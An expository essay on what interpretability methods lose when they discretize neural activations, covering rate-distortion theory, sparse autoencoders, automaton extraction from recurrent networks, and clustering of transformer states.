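# What is lost when neural activations are discretized for interpretation

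## Activations, codes and the theory of lossy description

A neural network computes in layers. When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one). In a mid-sized model, this list may contain 4,096 numbers. Any information about the text that affects the model's output, such as the text's language or whether a request is harmful, has to pass through activations like these.

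Nobody can read an activation's 4,096 numbers at once, and reading them one at a time helps little. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) attributes this difficulty to activations being dense and continuous, so that unrelated information mixes in the same entries and no feature is ever completely off. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what networks compute, therefore often replace the activation with a code, a description made of countable parts. A person can list the parts, label them, and look up the inputs on which each part occurs.

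A finite code cannot in general specify a vector of real numbers exactly, so replacing activations with a code loses information. The loss matters most when somebody draws a safety conclusion from the code. Suppose an auditor finds no sign of deception among the parts of the code and infers that there is none in the model's state. The auditor is making a completeness claim, which assumes that the explanation leaves out nothing that matters. Whether the claim holds depends on which concepts survived the compression. A concept here is any property of the input or of the model's state that a part of the code might capture. Much of the mathematical theory of lossy compression, which dates from the middle of the twentieth century, applies to this problem.

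### Four kinds of code

The crudest code is a cluster label. An algorithm such as k-means searches for K centre vectors that minimize the average squared distance from each activation to its nearest centre, then labels each activation with the number of that centre. The list of centres is called a codebook. Replacing each vector with its nearest codebook entry is called vector quantization, and it makes all activations in a cluster identical.

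A richer code adds several codebook entries together. In the version Tamkin and colleagues use, the network picks the k entries with the highest cosine similarity to the activation (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors) and passes on their unweighted sum.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also builds the activation from a list of vectors, its dictionary, but gives each vector a strength. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard form as

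$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

Here x is the activation, z is the code and x̂ is the reconstruction. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and each latent has its own dictionary vector, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. Training minimizes the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty on the sum of the latents' strengths, which pushes most latents to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues prefer TopK, a variant that drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents. Both kinds of SAE are only partly discrete, because each latent either fires or doesn't, but the strength with which it fires is a real number. A researcher who labels a latent "French text" and notes only that it fired discards that strength.

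The last kind of code is text. One model writes an English description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Text of bounded length is fully discrete, but the number of possible texts is enormous.

These codes differ in granularity, or how finely they divide the space of activations. The number of parts available to a code and the number it may use at once determine its granularity.

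### Rate and distortion

Rounding a number to the nearest integer is a form of quantization, and Gray and Neuhoff (1998), in *Quantization*, date the first analysis of it to 1898. They define a quantizer generally as a set of cells that divide up the possible inputs, with one reproduction value for each cell. Rate and distortion describe its performance. The rate is the number of bits needed to transmit the code, so a choice among N equally long labels takes $\log_2 N$ bits. The distortion is the average of a chosen measure of the gap between input and reproduction, usually the squared error. Smaller cells lower the distortion and raise the rate.

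Claude Shannon began the theory of this trade-off in 1948 and developed it fully in 1959. Its central object is the rate-distortion function, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, state as

$$R(D) = \min_{p(\tilde{x}|x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(x,\tilde{x})]\le D} I(X;\tilde{X}).$$

The minimum is over all ways of assigning reproductions x̃ to inputs x, including random ones, that keep the average distortion within D. The mutual information $I(X;\tilde{X})$ is the average number of bits that the reproduction carries about the input. No code achieves distortion D with fewer than R(D) bits.

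For a Gaussian (bell-curve) variable with variance σ² and squared error D, the rate-distortion function is $R(D)=\tfrac12\log_2(\sigma^2/D)$, so each extra bit cuts the squared error to a quarter. Variance explained, the score that interpretability papers report most often, is 1 − D/σ², or one minus the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance. A code that always returns the average activation scores zero, and a perfect one scores 100%.

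Describing an activation with 4,096 independent Gaussian dimensions of equal variance well enough to explain 90% of that variance (D/σ² = 0.1) takes $\tfrac12\log_2 10 \approx 1.66$ bits per dimension, or about 6,800 bits in all. A label from a list of 65,536 clusters carries 16 bits. With only 16 bits for all 4,096 dimensions, the error is at least $2^{-32/4096}$ of the variance, so the label explains at most about 0.5% of the variance.

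An SAE with 64 of 16,384 latents active does better. Naming the 64 latents in order takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, but the order does not matter. Ignoring it saves 296 bits, so about 600 are enough to identify which latents fired. Recording their strengths adds 448 bits at 7 bits each, the precision that *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) assumes. The table compares the four kinds of code for the same imaginary activation.

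| Code | Example | Bits | Most variance it could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster label | 1 of 65,536 | 16 | 0.5% |
| Sum of codebook entries | 8 of 10,000 | 91 | 3% |
| SAE code | 64 of 16,384, with 7-bit strengths | 1,048 | 30% |
| Text | 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 | at most 1,562 | 41% |

The figure for text is an overestimate, since real English is predictable and carries far fewer bits than a random string of tokens. The last column holds for equal-variance Gaussian data, which is the worst case. Liberty, Padaki and Ingber (2026) note in *Provably Near-Optimal PQ in the Extended Zador Model* that among all data with a given covariance, Gaussian data is the hardest to compress in Shannon's sense. If a network's activations fell into 65,536 tight clumps, a 16-bit label would explain nearly all their variance.

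Real activations have structure that a code can exploit. Ayonrinde and colleagues analyze an SAE for GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. About 65 of the SAE's 25,000 latents fire per token, and the code explains 93% of the variance. With k active latents, B bits per strength and a dictionary of M vectors, the rate is at most $k(B+\log_2 M)$. This gives 1,405 bits per token, against 5,376 for sending all 768 numbers at 7 bits each. Equal-variance Gaussian data in 768 dimensions would need at least 1,473 bits for the same share of variance explained. The SAE uses fewer bits than that, which would be impossible if GPT-2's activations were featureless noise, though some of the saving may come merely from one or a few directions holding much of the variance.

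SAE papers often report the rate as the number of active latents rather than in bits. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) does this explicitly. It assumes that sender and receiver agree on the dictionary beforehand, so the sender transmits only the code, and it uses the number of active latents as a proxy for the rate. This proxy fails at the extremes. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly and explain nothing, because it would just be a list of all possible activations. The problem shows up when the rate is measured in bits. If every 128-token sequence had its own latent, identifying the right one would take about 2,000 bits, more than the ordinary GPT-2 code needs. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, apparently multiplying by 7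 where their formula adds it, but the ordering is the same either way.) Ayonrinde and colleagues also use the total bit count, the description length, to choose a dictionary's size.

A code can have low rate and low distortion and still be unreadable. Mencattini and colleagues prove, in a toy model with known concepts, that when concepts often occur together, an SAE on a tight budget reduces its error by using one latent for a mixture of them. Forcing each latent to represent a single concept then requires a higher rate or increases the error. Their exact formulas assume orthogonal concepts that are either on or off, which may not hold for real activations, but the same tendency to mix concepts is plausible well beyond the toy model.

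### Which directions get no bits

Real activations vary far more along some directions than others. Kipnis, Eldar and Goldsmith (2018), in *Analog-to-Digital Compression*, give the best way to divide a budget of bits among independent Gaussian components with variances $\sigma_i^2$. Pick a threshold θ, the water level, and set

$$R_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\theta}\right), \qquad D=\sum_i \min(\sigma_i^2,\theta).$$

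In reverse water-filling, components with variance above the water level θ get enough bits to reduce their error to θ. Components at or below θ get none, and the reconstruction replaces them with their average values. For example, if four components have variances of 16, 4, 1 and 0.25 and θ is 1, they get 2, 1, 0 and 0 bits. The code explains 85% of the variance but omits half of the components. As the bit budget shrinks, θ rises and more components get no bits. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) finds that, at the end of this process, only the component with the largest variance still gets any bits.

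Variance is enough to describe a Gaussian component, but a rare concept can be easy to detect and still contribute almost no variance. In the earlier example of 4,096 equal-variance dimensions, suppose 1 input in 1,000 contains a concept that shifts the activation by eight standard deviations along one direction. A detector with a threshold at four standard deviations along that direction would misclassify about 3 in 100,000 of the inputs with the concept, and the same fraction of those without it. Yet the concept contributes only 0.001 × 64 = 0.064 of one dimension's variance, out of 4,096 dimensions. A code that explained 90% of the variance and then lost the concept entirely would still explain 89.998%.

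This loss happens because the score hardly changes when the concept is missing, not because bits are scarce. Flagging an event that happens once in 1,000 inputs takes about 0.011 bits per input on average, and an ideal coder that knew the full distribution would include the flag. But training to improve the score creates little pressure to give the concept a dictionary entry, and a researcher cannot tell from the score whether it has one.

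### Why more clusters help so slowly

Adding clusters also reduces error more slowly when the data fills more dimensions. When the number of clusters K is large, the squared error of the best possible clustering falls in proportion to $K^{-2/d}$, where d is the number of dimensions the data fills. Halving the squared error therefore takes $2^{d/2}$ times as many clusters. That is twice as many in 2 dimensions, 1,024 times as many in 20, and about $10^{15}$ times as many in 100, which is more than any dataset could populate.

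The law rests on a theorem of Paul Zador. In the version given in *Asymptotics for Optimal Empirical Quantization of Measures* (2024), the theorem covers very general distributions whose tails thin out quickly enough, but it gives an exact rate only if the data is not confined to a set of zero volume. Activations that lie in a 20-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space follow the law with d = 20. Interpreting activations by clustering therefore depends on their being clumped or low-dimensional, because otherwise the clusters stay coarse at any practical K.

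The law also holds only in the limit of large K, and practical codebooks are small. Liberty and colleagues measured k-means with 256 centres on Gaussian data in 4 to 32 dimensions. The high-resolution formula overestimated the error by up to 14% when the variances were very unequal, and Shannon's bound underestimated it by 6% to 35%. One reason for the overestimate is that k-means in effect ignores weak directions, much as reverse water-filling does. With few centres, it lowers the error most by spreading them along the strong directions, so two activations that differ only along a weak direction usually get the same label.

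### Choosing what counts as loss

All the results so far measure distortion by squared error, and compression would discard different information under a different measure. Kipnis and colleagues describe the standard adjustment from audio coding, where engineers weight each frequency by its importance to the listener before applying the water-filling rule. In the four-component example, a weight of 100 on the weakest component raises its effective variance from 0.25 to 25, so it receives the largest share of the bits instead of none.

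Tishby and colleagues make the stronger claim that an arbitrary choice of distortion function is an arbitrary choice of features. In their example of speech, a transcript is orders of magnitude smaller than the recording and keeps all the words, but it is a poor code for identifying the speaker. Measuring error in the waveform cannot determine whether someone needs the words or the speaker's identity.

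Their remedy, the information bottleneck, is to name a second variable Y that defines what is relevant, and to look for the code that minimizes

$$I(\tilde{X};X)-\beta\, I(\tilde{X};Y).$$

The first term is the rate. The second is the information the code keeps about Y, and β sets its weight relative to the rate. At β = 0 every input gets the same code, and as β grows the code becomes arbitrarily detailed. The distortion function follows from the mathematics, so nobody has to specify it. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the predictions of Y made from x and from its code. Two activations can therefore share a code if they imply the same thing about Y, however far apart they lie.

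If Y is whether the model is about to deceive the user, one bit can record it. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) notes that a code with |T| possible values carries at most $\log_2|T|$ bits about its input, which is 16 bits for 65,536 clusters. A cluster label could therefore preserve the one distinction an auditor wants, while a code of several thousand bits, fitted to squared error, could miss it. However, the method needs examples of inputs paired with values of Y. Ordinary text supplies these for next-word prediction, but someone has to produce them for deception, and nobody can specify Y for a concept they have not thought of.

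The data-processing inequality guarantees that a code computed from the activation alone carries no more information about any variable Y than the activation does. The same limit applies to anything computed from the code alone, such as a reconstruction or a written summary. If two activations have the same code, no later step that uses only the code can tell them apart. However, the inequality doesn't limit how easy the information is to extract. A latent that fires exactly when a concept is present adds no information to the activation, but it may save an analyst a great deal of work.

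### The activation as a compressed description

The same inequality applies inside the network, where each activation is a function of the input. According to one influential account, the activation is already a lossy code. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by assigning the features overlapping directions and tolerating some interference. Researchers call this superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) try to measure it using information theory.

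They train an SAE on a layer, take each latent's share $p_i$ of the total strength across many inputs, and compute the entropy $H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$. They define the number of effective features as $F=e^{H(p)}$, which is the number of equally used latents that would have the same entropy. Dividing F by the number of neurons N gives the degree of superposition. For example, five effective features in two neurons give a degree of 2.5. They interpret a value above 1 to mean that the layer compresses more features than it can hold without interference.

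In toy networks that compress 20 features into 5 neurons, the SAE-based measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values taken from the networks' weights. Bereska and colleagues also tested small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. Compressing the reversing models into fewer dimensions raised the degree of superposition from about 0.3 towards 1, but it did not exceed 1 in either task. Further compression only reduced the number of effective features along with the number of neurons, until performance collapsed. The researchers suggest that superposition needs features that are absent from most inputs, whereas sorting uses all of its features on nearly every input.

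The step from entropy to a number of neurons is less rigorous than the paper suggests. Shannon's source coding theorem is about bits per symbol, and it does not establish how many real-valued neurons would hold a set of features that can occur together. The counts also depend on the SAE. Under a weak sparsity penalty, they kept growing with the dictionary. For one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, the paper gives 5,600 effective features in its text and a peak of 10,000 in a figure caption. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks under identical settings rather than trusting any absolute count. Because the entropy weights latents by use, a rare feature barely affects F, just as it barely affects variance explained.

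Their framing, which is more useful than the number, describes two nested compression problems. The network compresses its input subject to doing its task well, and the SAE then compresses the activation subject to a small squared error. Because the two problems have different distortion measures, an SAE can use latents to encode variation that the network never uses and lose a small component that the output depends on.

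### Testing what a code has kept

A splice test measures that kind of loss directly. The experimenter replaces the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, runs the remaining layers, and records how the predictions change. The usual metrics are the rise in the model's prediction loss and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered predictions, so the test is closely related to the information bottleneck with the next token as Y.

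How good a reconstruction looks depends on the baseline. When Gao and colleagues spliced a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, the reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the performance lost by setting the activation to zero, but the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They prefer the compute comparison because zeroing damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well against it.

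Averaging can hide rare but serious damage in the splice test, as it can in variance explained. If losing a concept does serious damage on 1 input in 1,000, the average over ordinary text changes by only a thousandth of that damage. Testing on inputs that contain the concept solves this, but requires knowing which concept to look for.

A linear probe tests for one concept at a time. It computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and compares it with a threshold, and the experimenter trains it on inputs that people have labelled for the concept. Comparing a probe trained on the original activations with one trained on the reconstructions shows whether the code has lost information that a linear classifier could use. Gao and colleagues ran a narrower version on 61 labelled tasks, restricting each probe to a single latent, to find out whether the dictionary had a separate latent for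 the concept. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Gao and colleagues add that their test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Success on the 61 chosen tasks would not show that the code is complete, because a completeness claim also covers concepts outside those tasks.

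## Recurrent network states turned into finite automata

The oldest attempts to replace activations with a discrete code date from around 1990 and concern recurrent neural networks (RNNs). An RNN reads a string one symbol at a time. After each symbol $x_t$, it computes a new activation, its hidden state, from the symbol and the previous hidden state:

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

After a recurrent network processes the last symbol of a string, a classifier uses the hidden state to accept or reject the string. A deterministic finite automaton also accepts or rejects strings, using a finite set of states. It has a start state, a table giving the next state for every state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. A person can draw a five-state automaton and check it by hand.

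Regular languages are the sets of strings that finite automata can recognize. *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks* (Watrous and Kuhn, 1991) describes training RNNs on simple regular languages of 0s and 1s and gives a method for extracting an automaton from a trained network. Much of the later work assumes that the hidden states of an RNN trained on a regular language tend to gather into well-formed regions that correspond to the states of the language's smallest automaton. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) calls this the clustering hypothesis. If this hypothesis is right, replacing a hidden state with the label of its region discards only variation that never affects the output.

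### From hidden states to an automaton

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on many strings and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Divide the recorded states into cells.
3. For each cell and symbol, draw an arrow to the cell where the next hidden state falls. Mark the cells in which the network accepts.
4. Merge cells that no further input could tell apart, using a standard minimization algorithm.

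Early researchers divided the network's state space into cells by cutting each unit's range into equal intervals. Even with two intervals per unit, a network with 50 units has $2^{50}$ cells, or about $10^{15}$. K-means avoids this exponential growth, but the researcher has to choose the number of clusters, K. *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cohen, Caciularu and colleagues, 2017) uses the smallest K whose automaton agrees with the network on more than 99% of validation strings.

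Consider the language of strings with an even number of 1s. Its smallest automaton has two states, even and odd. A 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing. Suppose an RNN with two hidden units has learned this language and its hidden states form four tight clusters. The first unit records the last symbol, which the task doesn't require, and the second records whether the count of 1s is odd.

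| Clump | Hidden state | Count of 1s | Next clump on 0 | Next clump on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | even | A | D |
| B | (0, 1) | odd | B | C |
| C | (4, 0) | even | A | D |
| D | (4, 1) | odd | B | C |

With K = 4, every clump gets its own cell. A and C both accept and have the same successors, so minimization merges them. It merges B and D for the same reason, which leaves the correct two-state automaton.

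With K = 3, k-means has to merge two neighbouring clumps, say A and B. On a 1, A leads to D but B leads to C, so the merged cell has two arrows for the same symbol. A deterministic automaton can't contain such a transition conflict, and a common remedy is to keep the more frequent arrow. If that is the arrow to D, the automaton loses the count at every 0 and rejects 101, even though that string contains two 1s.

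With K = 2, the cell depends only on the last symbol. Every 0 leads to one cell and every 1 to the other, so transitions never conflict, but each cell mixes accepting and rejecting states. If the four clumps are equally common, the cell label explains 94% of the variance but carries no information about the count, the only thing the network was trained to compute.

A transition conflict is a useful warning because finding one requires no labelled data, but the absence of conflicts proves little. Cohen and colleagues found none in their experiments, and they attribute this to the continuity of the RNN's update, which sends nearby states to nearby states. However, continuity doesn't rule out conflicts, because two nearby states can still be sent to opposite sides of a cell boundary.

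### Kolen's objection

*Fool's Gold* (John Kolen, 1993) argued that extraction can produce automata that aren't really in the network. Kolen starts from the standard definition in automata theory, that two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Clustering groups states only by distance, which isn't part of this definition.

His first example is a three-unit network that receives no input and outputs A or B depending on the sign of one unit. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. At first, all of them gave the same output. By the seventeenth step some gave A and others B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region the network visits. Because the network is chaotic, points in any cell, however small, eventually follow different paths, and the deterministic system looks random to an observer who sees only the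 cells. The distances between points grow exponentially, so halving the width of a cell delays this divergence by only a few steps.

Kolen's other example is a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes "r" or "l" for the half of the wheel where the dot is. Each turn produces a run of r's followed by a run of l's of nearly equal length. Across all wheel speeds, these strings form a context-free language, which no finite automaton can recognize. If the observer divides the same wheel into three regions, the strings form a context-sensitive language, which is more complex. He concludes that "the researcher's bias" determines whether a continuous system counts as a finite automaton.

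The complexity in the wheel example comes partly from pooling wheels with different speeds, which weakens the example. With two regions, a wheel at one fixed speed produces at most three different runs. The chaos example is sound, but it doesn't show how often training on a regular language produces a chaotic network. Kolen's objection applies to people who use the automaton to explain the network. He grants that it doesn't matter to an engineer who wants only the automaton and will discard the network.

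### Tests on the Tomita grammars

Most experiments on this question use the Tomita grammars, seven regular languages of 0s and 1s from 1982. Grammar 1 contains the strings made only of 1s, grammar 4 those without three 0s in a row, and grammar 5 those with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested k-means extraction on these languages with different initial hidden states and numbers of clusters (K). For each grammar, they trained ten networks with different random initial hidden states and extracted an automaton from each at every K from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 attempts per grammar. The share of attempts that produced a fully accurate automaton ranged from 50% on grammar 3 to 100% on grammar 1, with a mean of 75%. Many failures came from setting K too low, and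 with a large enough K the initial state hardly mattered.

Wang and colleagues present this as an answer to Kolen. It is good evidence that networks trained on these languages usually form separable clusters. But they varied the initial state before training, whereas Kolen followed nearby states through one trained network.

In their data, the extracted automaton can also be more accurate than the network, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to explain the network. After 40 rounds of training on grammar 4, the network correctly classified every test string of up to 15 symbols but only about 1% of strings of 200 symbols. The automaton classified all the long strings correctly, so it badly misdescribes the network's behavior on them. A plausible reason for the difference is that small errors in the hidden state build up over a long string, while an automaton returns to an exact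 state after every symbol. Das and Mozer, who built a network that clusters its own states during training, assumed that the true state is discrete and that noise has corrupted it. On that view, quantization removes only noise, but that noise may cause the network's mistakes.

Fidelity is the share of strings on which the automaton and the network agree. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used k-means clustering to extract automata from five kinds of RNN. On grammars 5 and 6, where changing one symbol always or nearly always changes whether a string is accepted, only two of the five kinds ever yielded a correct automaton. In a separate test with four mislabelled training strings, fidelity was mostly above 0.9 but fell to 0.40 for one network on grammar 7. Fidelity for that kind of network improved as the number of clusters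 increased.

### Refining the cells with counterexamples

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) divides the network's state space into cells during extraction rather than in advance. It uses L\*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by asking a teacher whether particular strings belong to the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. Running the RNN on a string answers the first kind of question. To check a proposed automaton, the method compares it with a second automaton built from the cells, starting with very few of them.

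When the proposed automaton and the partition disagree, the network's output determines which one to revise. In the example above, the strings 0 and 10 both end in the merged cell of A and B, while a correct proposal puts them in different states. Adding a 1 to each gives 01 and 101. The network rejects 01 and accepts 101, so the cell was too coarse, and the method splits it. If the network's output had differed from the proposal's instead, L\* would have received the string as a counterexample and revised the automaton. After an initial, more aggressive split, each refinement adds exactly one cell.

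The extraction method of Weiss and colleagues recovered all seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds each. On the networks they tested, dividing each neuron's activation range into equal intervals often produced more than 60,000 states without finishing in 1,000 seconds. The resulting automata were very accurate on the strings they covered, possibly because nearly every hidden state was in its own cell.

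The method also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network had learned to recognize simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. K-means clustering of the network's states, with up to 100 clusters, produced an automaton that rejected every string, so anyone who relied on that automaton would have missed the flaw.

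This is a substantial reply to Kolen, because every state in the final automaton is justified by strings that the network has classified. The researcher's choice of cells affects only which strings the search tries. However, agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network, as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge. The final automaton also reveals less about how the hidden state represents strings, because it describes which strings the network accepts.

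### Discrete bottlenecks in game-playing networks

In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) put the discrete code inside the network, as Tamkin and colleagues later did with codebooks. They trained two quantized bottleneck networks, which are autoencoders whose middle units can take only the values −1, 0 and 1. One reconstructed the hidden states of an RNN that plays Atari games, and the other reconstructed the features extracted from the screen. They then inserted both into the RNN, which is in effect a splice test, and where the score dropped they retrained the combined network to match the original's action probabilities. Finally, they listed the codes that occurred during play and merged equivalent ones, producing a finite-state machine that chooses an action in each state.

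The ranges below cover four bottleneck sizes, after any retraining.

| Game | Original score | Score with discrete codes | States before merging | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

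The small automata showed that the network used no memory in Pong, where the next state depended only on the current screen. In Bowling and Freeway, it played a fixed sequence of actions regardless of the screen.

A low average error can hide failures in rare but important situations, as Breakout shows. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The bottlenecks reconstructed this rare moment poorly, so the discretized player never pressed the button and ran out of time. This happened even though Koul and colleagues had added random actions when collecting training data to make it more varied. They noticed the failure because the game's score depends on the missing state. Where retraining was necessary, the machine describes the retrained network, which may differ from the original even when their scores match.

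### When the language is not regular

By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language is regular, meaning a finite automaton can recognize it, if and only if the strings over its alphabet fall into finitely many equivalence classes. Two strings are equivalent if adding the same continuation to both always gives two strings in the language or two outside it. The language of balanced parentheses has infinitely many classes, because strings with different numbers of unclosed parentheses need different numbers of closing ones, and the number unclosed has no limit.

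Weiss and colleagues ran their method on RNNs trained on balanced parentheses nested up to 11 deep. Each proposed automaton handled nesting up to some depth, and each counterexample typically extended that by one level. The final automata were correct up to depth 8 and agreed with their networks on 99.98% of the training strings. They still lacked the general rule, because an automaton has a separate state for each depth and nothing in it relates depth 8 to depth 9. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes RNNs that learn to predict non-regular languages and use the movement of their activations over time to generalize in ways that no finite automaton can.

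Strictly speaking, any network on a real computer is a finite automaton, because its numbers have limited precision. But 50 units at 32 bits each allow $2^{1600}$ states, which is too many for the automaton to be useful as an explanation.

### Automata from transformers

Extraction is harder for a transformer because it doesn't pass a single hidden state from one position to the next. One group trained an RNN to imitate the transformer and extracted an automaton from the RNN. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) argues that this automaton matches the RNN's states instead of the transformer's, and extracts automata directly from the transformer.

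Two 2025 papers find automaton-like states in some transformers. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* reports that late-layer neurons in GPT-2, trained on state-tracking problems, can be sorted by the transition rule they respond to. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models*, transformers learned two regular languages perfectly, and a linear classifier could separate the automaton's states in the models' activations. On a third language, accuracy reached only 98.3% and the states were intermixed. The clustering hypothesis may therefore hold only when the model has fully learned the language.

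To support formal verification, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) rewrite a one-layer transformer as an RNN in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*. They then approximate the RNN with a weighted automaton, whose transitions have numerical weights. The method tabulates the model's output on every pair of strings up to a chosen length, so the computation grows exponentially with that length. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, strings of at most two tokens give a table with about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. The RNN also uses the last token's attention query starting at its first step, so the last token must be available before the RNN reads the string.

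In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a process with four hidden states, grouped the activations into four cells with k-means, and compared the transitions between cells with the true ones, using Kullback–Leibler divergence (lower is better). When the visible symbols strongly indicated the hidden state, the error was 0.114, compared with 0.379 for shuffled labels. But an untrained transformer scored 0.120, so most of the apparent automaton came from the input and the architecture. When the symbols were less informative, training helped more, lowering the error from 0.271 to 0.221.

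With the weakest clues, the cells did no better than random labels, even though the transformers predicted almost as well as possible. A linear probe on the same activations still explained 78% of the variance in the probabilities that an ideal predictor would assign to the four hidden states. A probe on an untrained network again did about as well, so this result shows only that the activations contained information that the four cells had lost, not that the transformers had learned these probabilities.

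## Clustering the hidden states of a trained transformer

Researchers also cluster a transformer's activations without trying to extract an automaton. They leave the model unchanged, record its activations on a collection of texts, and give each token a single cluster label. The clusters depend on those texts, so they may describe the model poorly on others. Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested for this problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*.

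### Agreement on familiar and unfamiliar data

Friedman and colleagues trained transformers on strings of balanced brackets and on code completion, then simplified the trained models. They measured how often each simplified model agreed with its original, both on data like the training data and on new kinds of data, such as more deeply nested brackets.

The simplifications change attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The model computes a query vector and a key vector for each token. It then compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens and gives more weight to tokens whose keys match. To close brackets correctly, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, which it can do with attention.

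Singular value decomposition (SVD) keeps only the few directions along which the keys and queries vary most. Clustering applies vector quantization to the keys and queries. One-hot attention gives all the weight to the best-matching token.

On familiar bracket strings, a four-dimensional SVD was enough for nearly 100% agreement with the original model. Agreement was lower on new kinds of string. Clustering also produced gaps in agreement between familiar and new strings, though the paper shows their size only in a plot. For code completion, the researchers used only SVD. On words that had appeared earlier in the code, agreement was 75% for familiar code and 61% for unfamiliar code.

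An invented example shows how a clustered model can fail where the original succeeds. Suppose training strings are nested at most ten deep, and the keys form ten tight clusters, one for each depth. Replacing each key with the nearest of ten cluster centres then preserves the model's behavior on these strings almost perfectly. At depth 12, the original model may continue the same pattern, with a new key that the right query matches. The clustered model has no centre for depth 12, so it uses the nearest one, probably the one for depth 10, and cannot tell brackets at depths 10 and 12 apart.

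SVD has a similar weakness. If P is the projection onto the directions it keeps, its average squared error on new data is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\,\|(I-P)x\|^2,$$

where x is a key or query, measured from the average on familiar data. Fitting makes this quantity small only for familiar data. Much like reverse water-filling, SVD drops directions that hardly vary there, even if the model relies on them for other inputs.

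Simplification can also make a model look better than it is. On deeply nested strings, the model with one-hot attention was more accurate than the original. A plausible reason is that the original still gave the right bracket the most attention but gave too much to other tokens. Automata extracted from RNNs were also more accurate than the RNNs themselves on long strings.

High agreement on familiar data can't rule out either kind of gap, because many models agree on that data but disagree elsewhere. A claim about unfamiliar data needs a further assumption, for example that the new inputs vary along the same directions. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that this assumption is often false. They find that a change in the data rotates the subspace the model uses, so a dictionary fitted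 earlier no longer lines up with it. Their method realigns the dictionary using unlabeled activations from the new data, but someone has to collect examples of that data first.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers on synthetic tasks where several rules fit the familiar data perfectly but give different answers on new data. Attention patterns on the familiar data predicted which rule each model would follow. But when the researchers disabled some of these patterns, they found that a pattern could suppress the rule it predicted. The predictions worked because attention and behavior were correlated across many models. An auditor who has only one model, and no record of how similar models behaved on the new data, can't establish such a correlation.

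### Clusters as concepts

Most current work on clustering whole activations aims instead to find concepts that nobody specified in advance. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) introduced the approach for BERT, a Google language model. It calls each cluster a "latent concept", a term unrelated to the latents of an SAE.

The method, agglomerative hierarchical clustering, starts with every activation in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters until K remain. Under Ward's criterion, it always picks the merger that adds least to the total squared distance between activations and their cluster means. Merging clusters of sizes $n_A$ and $n_B$ with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ adds

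$$\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A+n_B}\,\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2.$$

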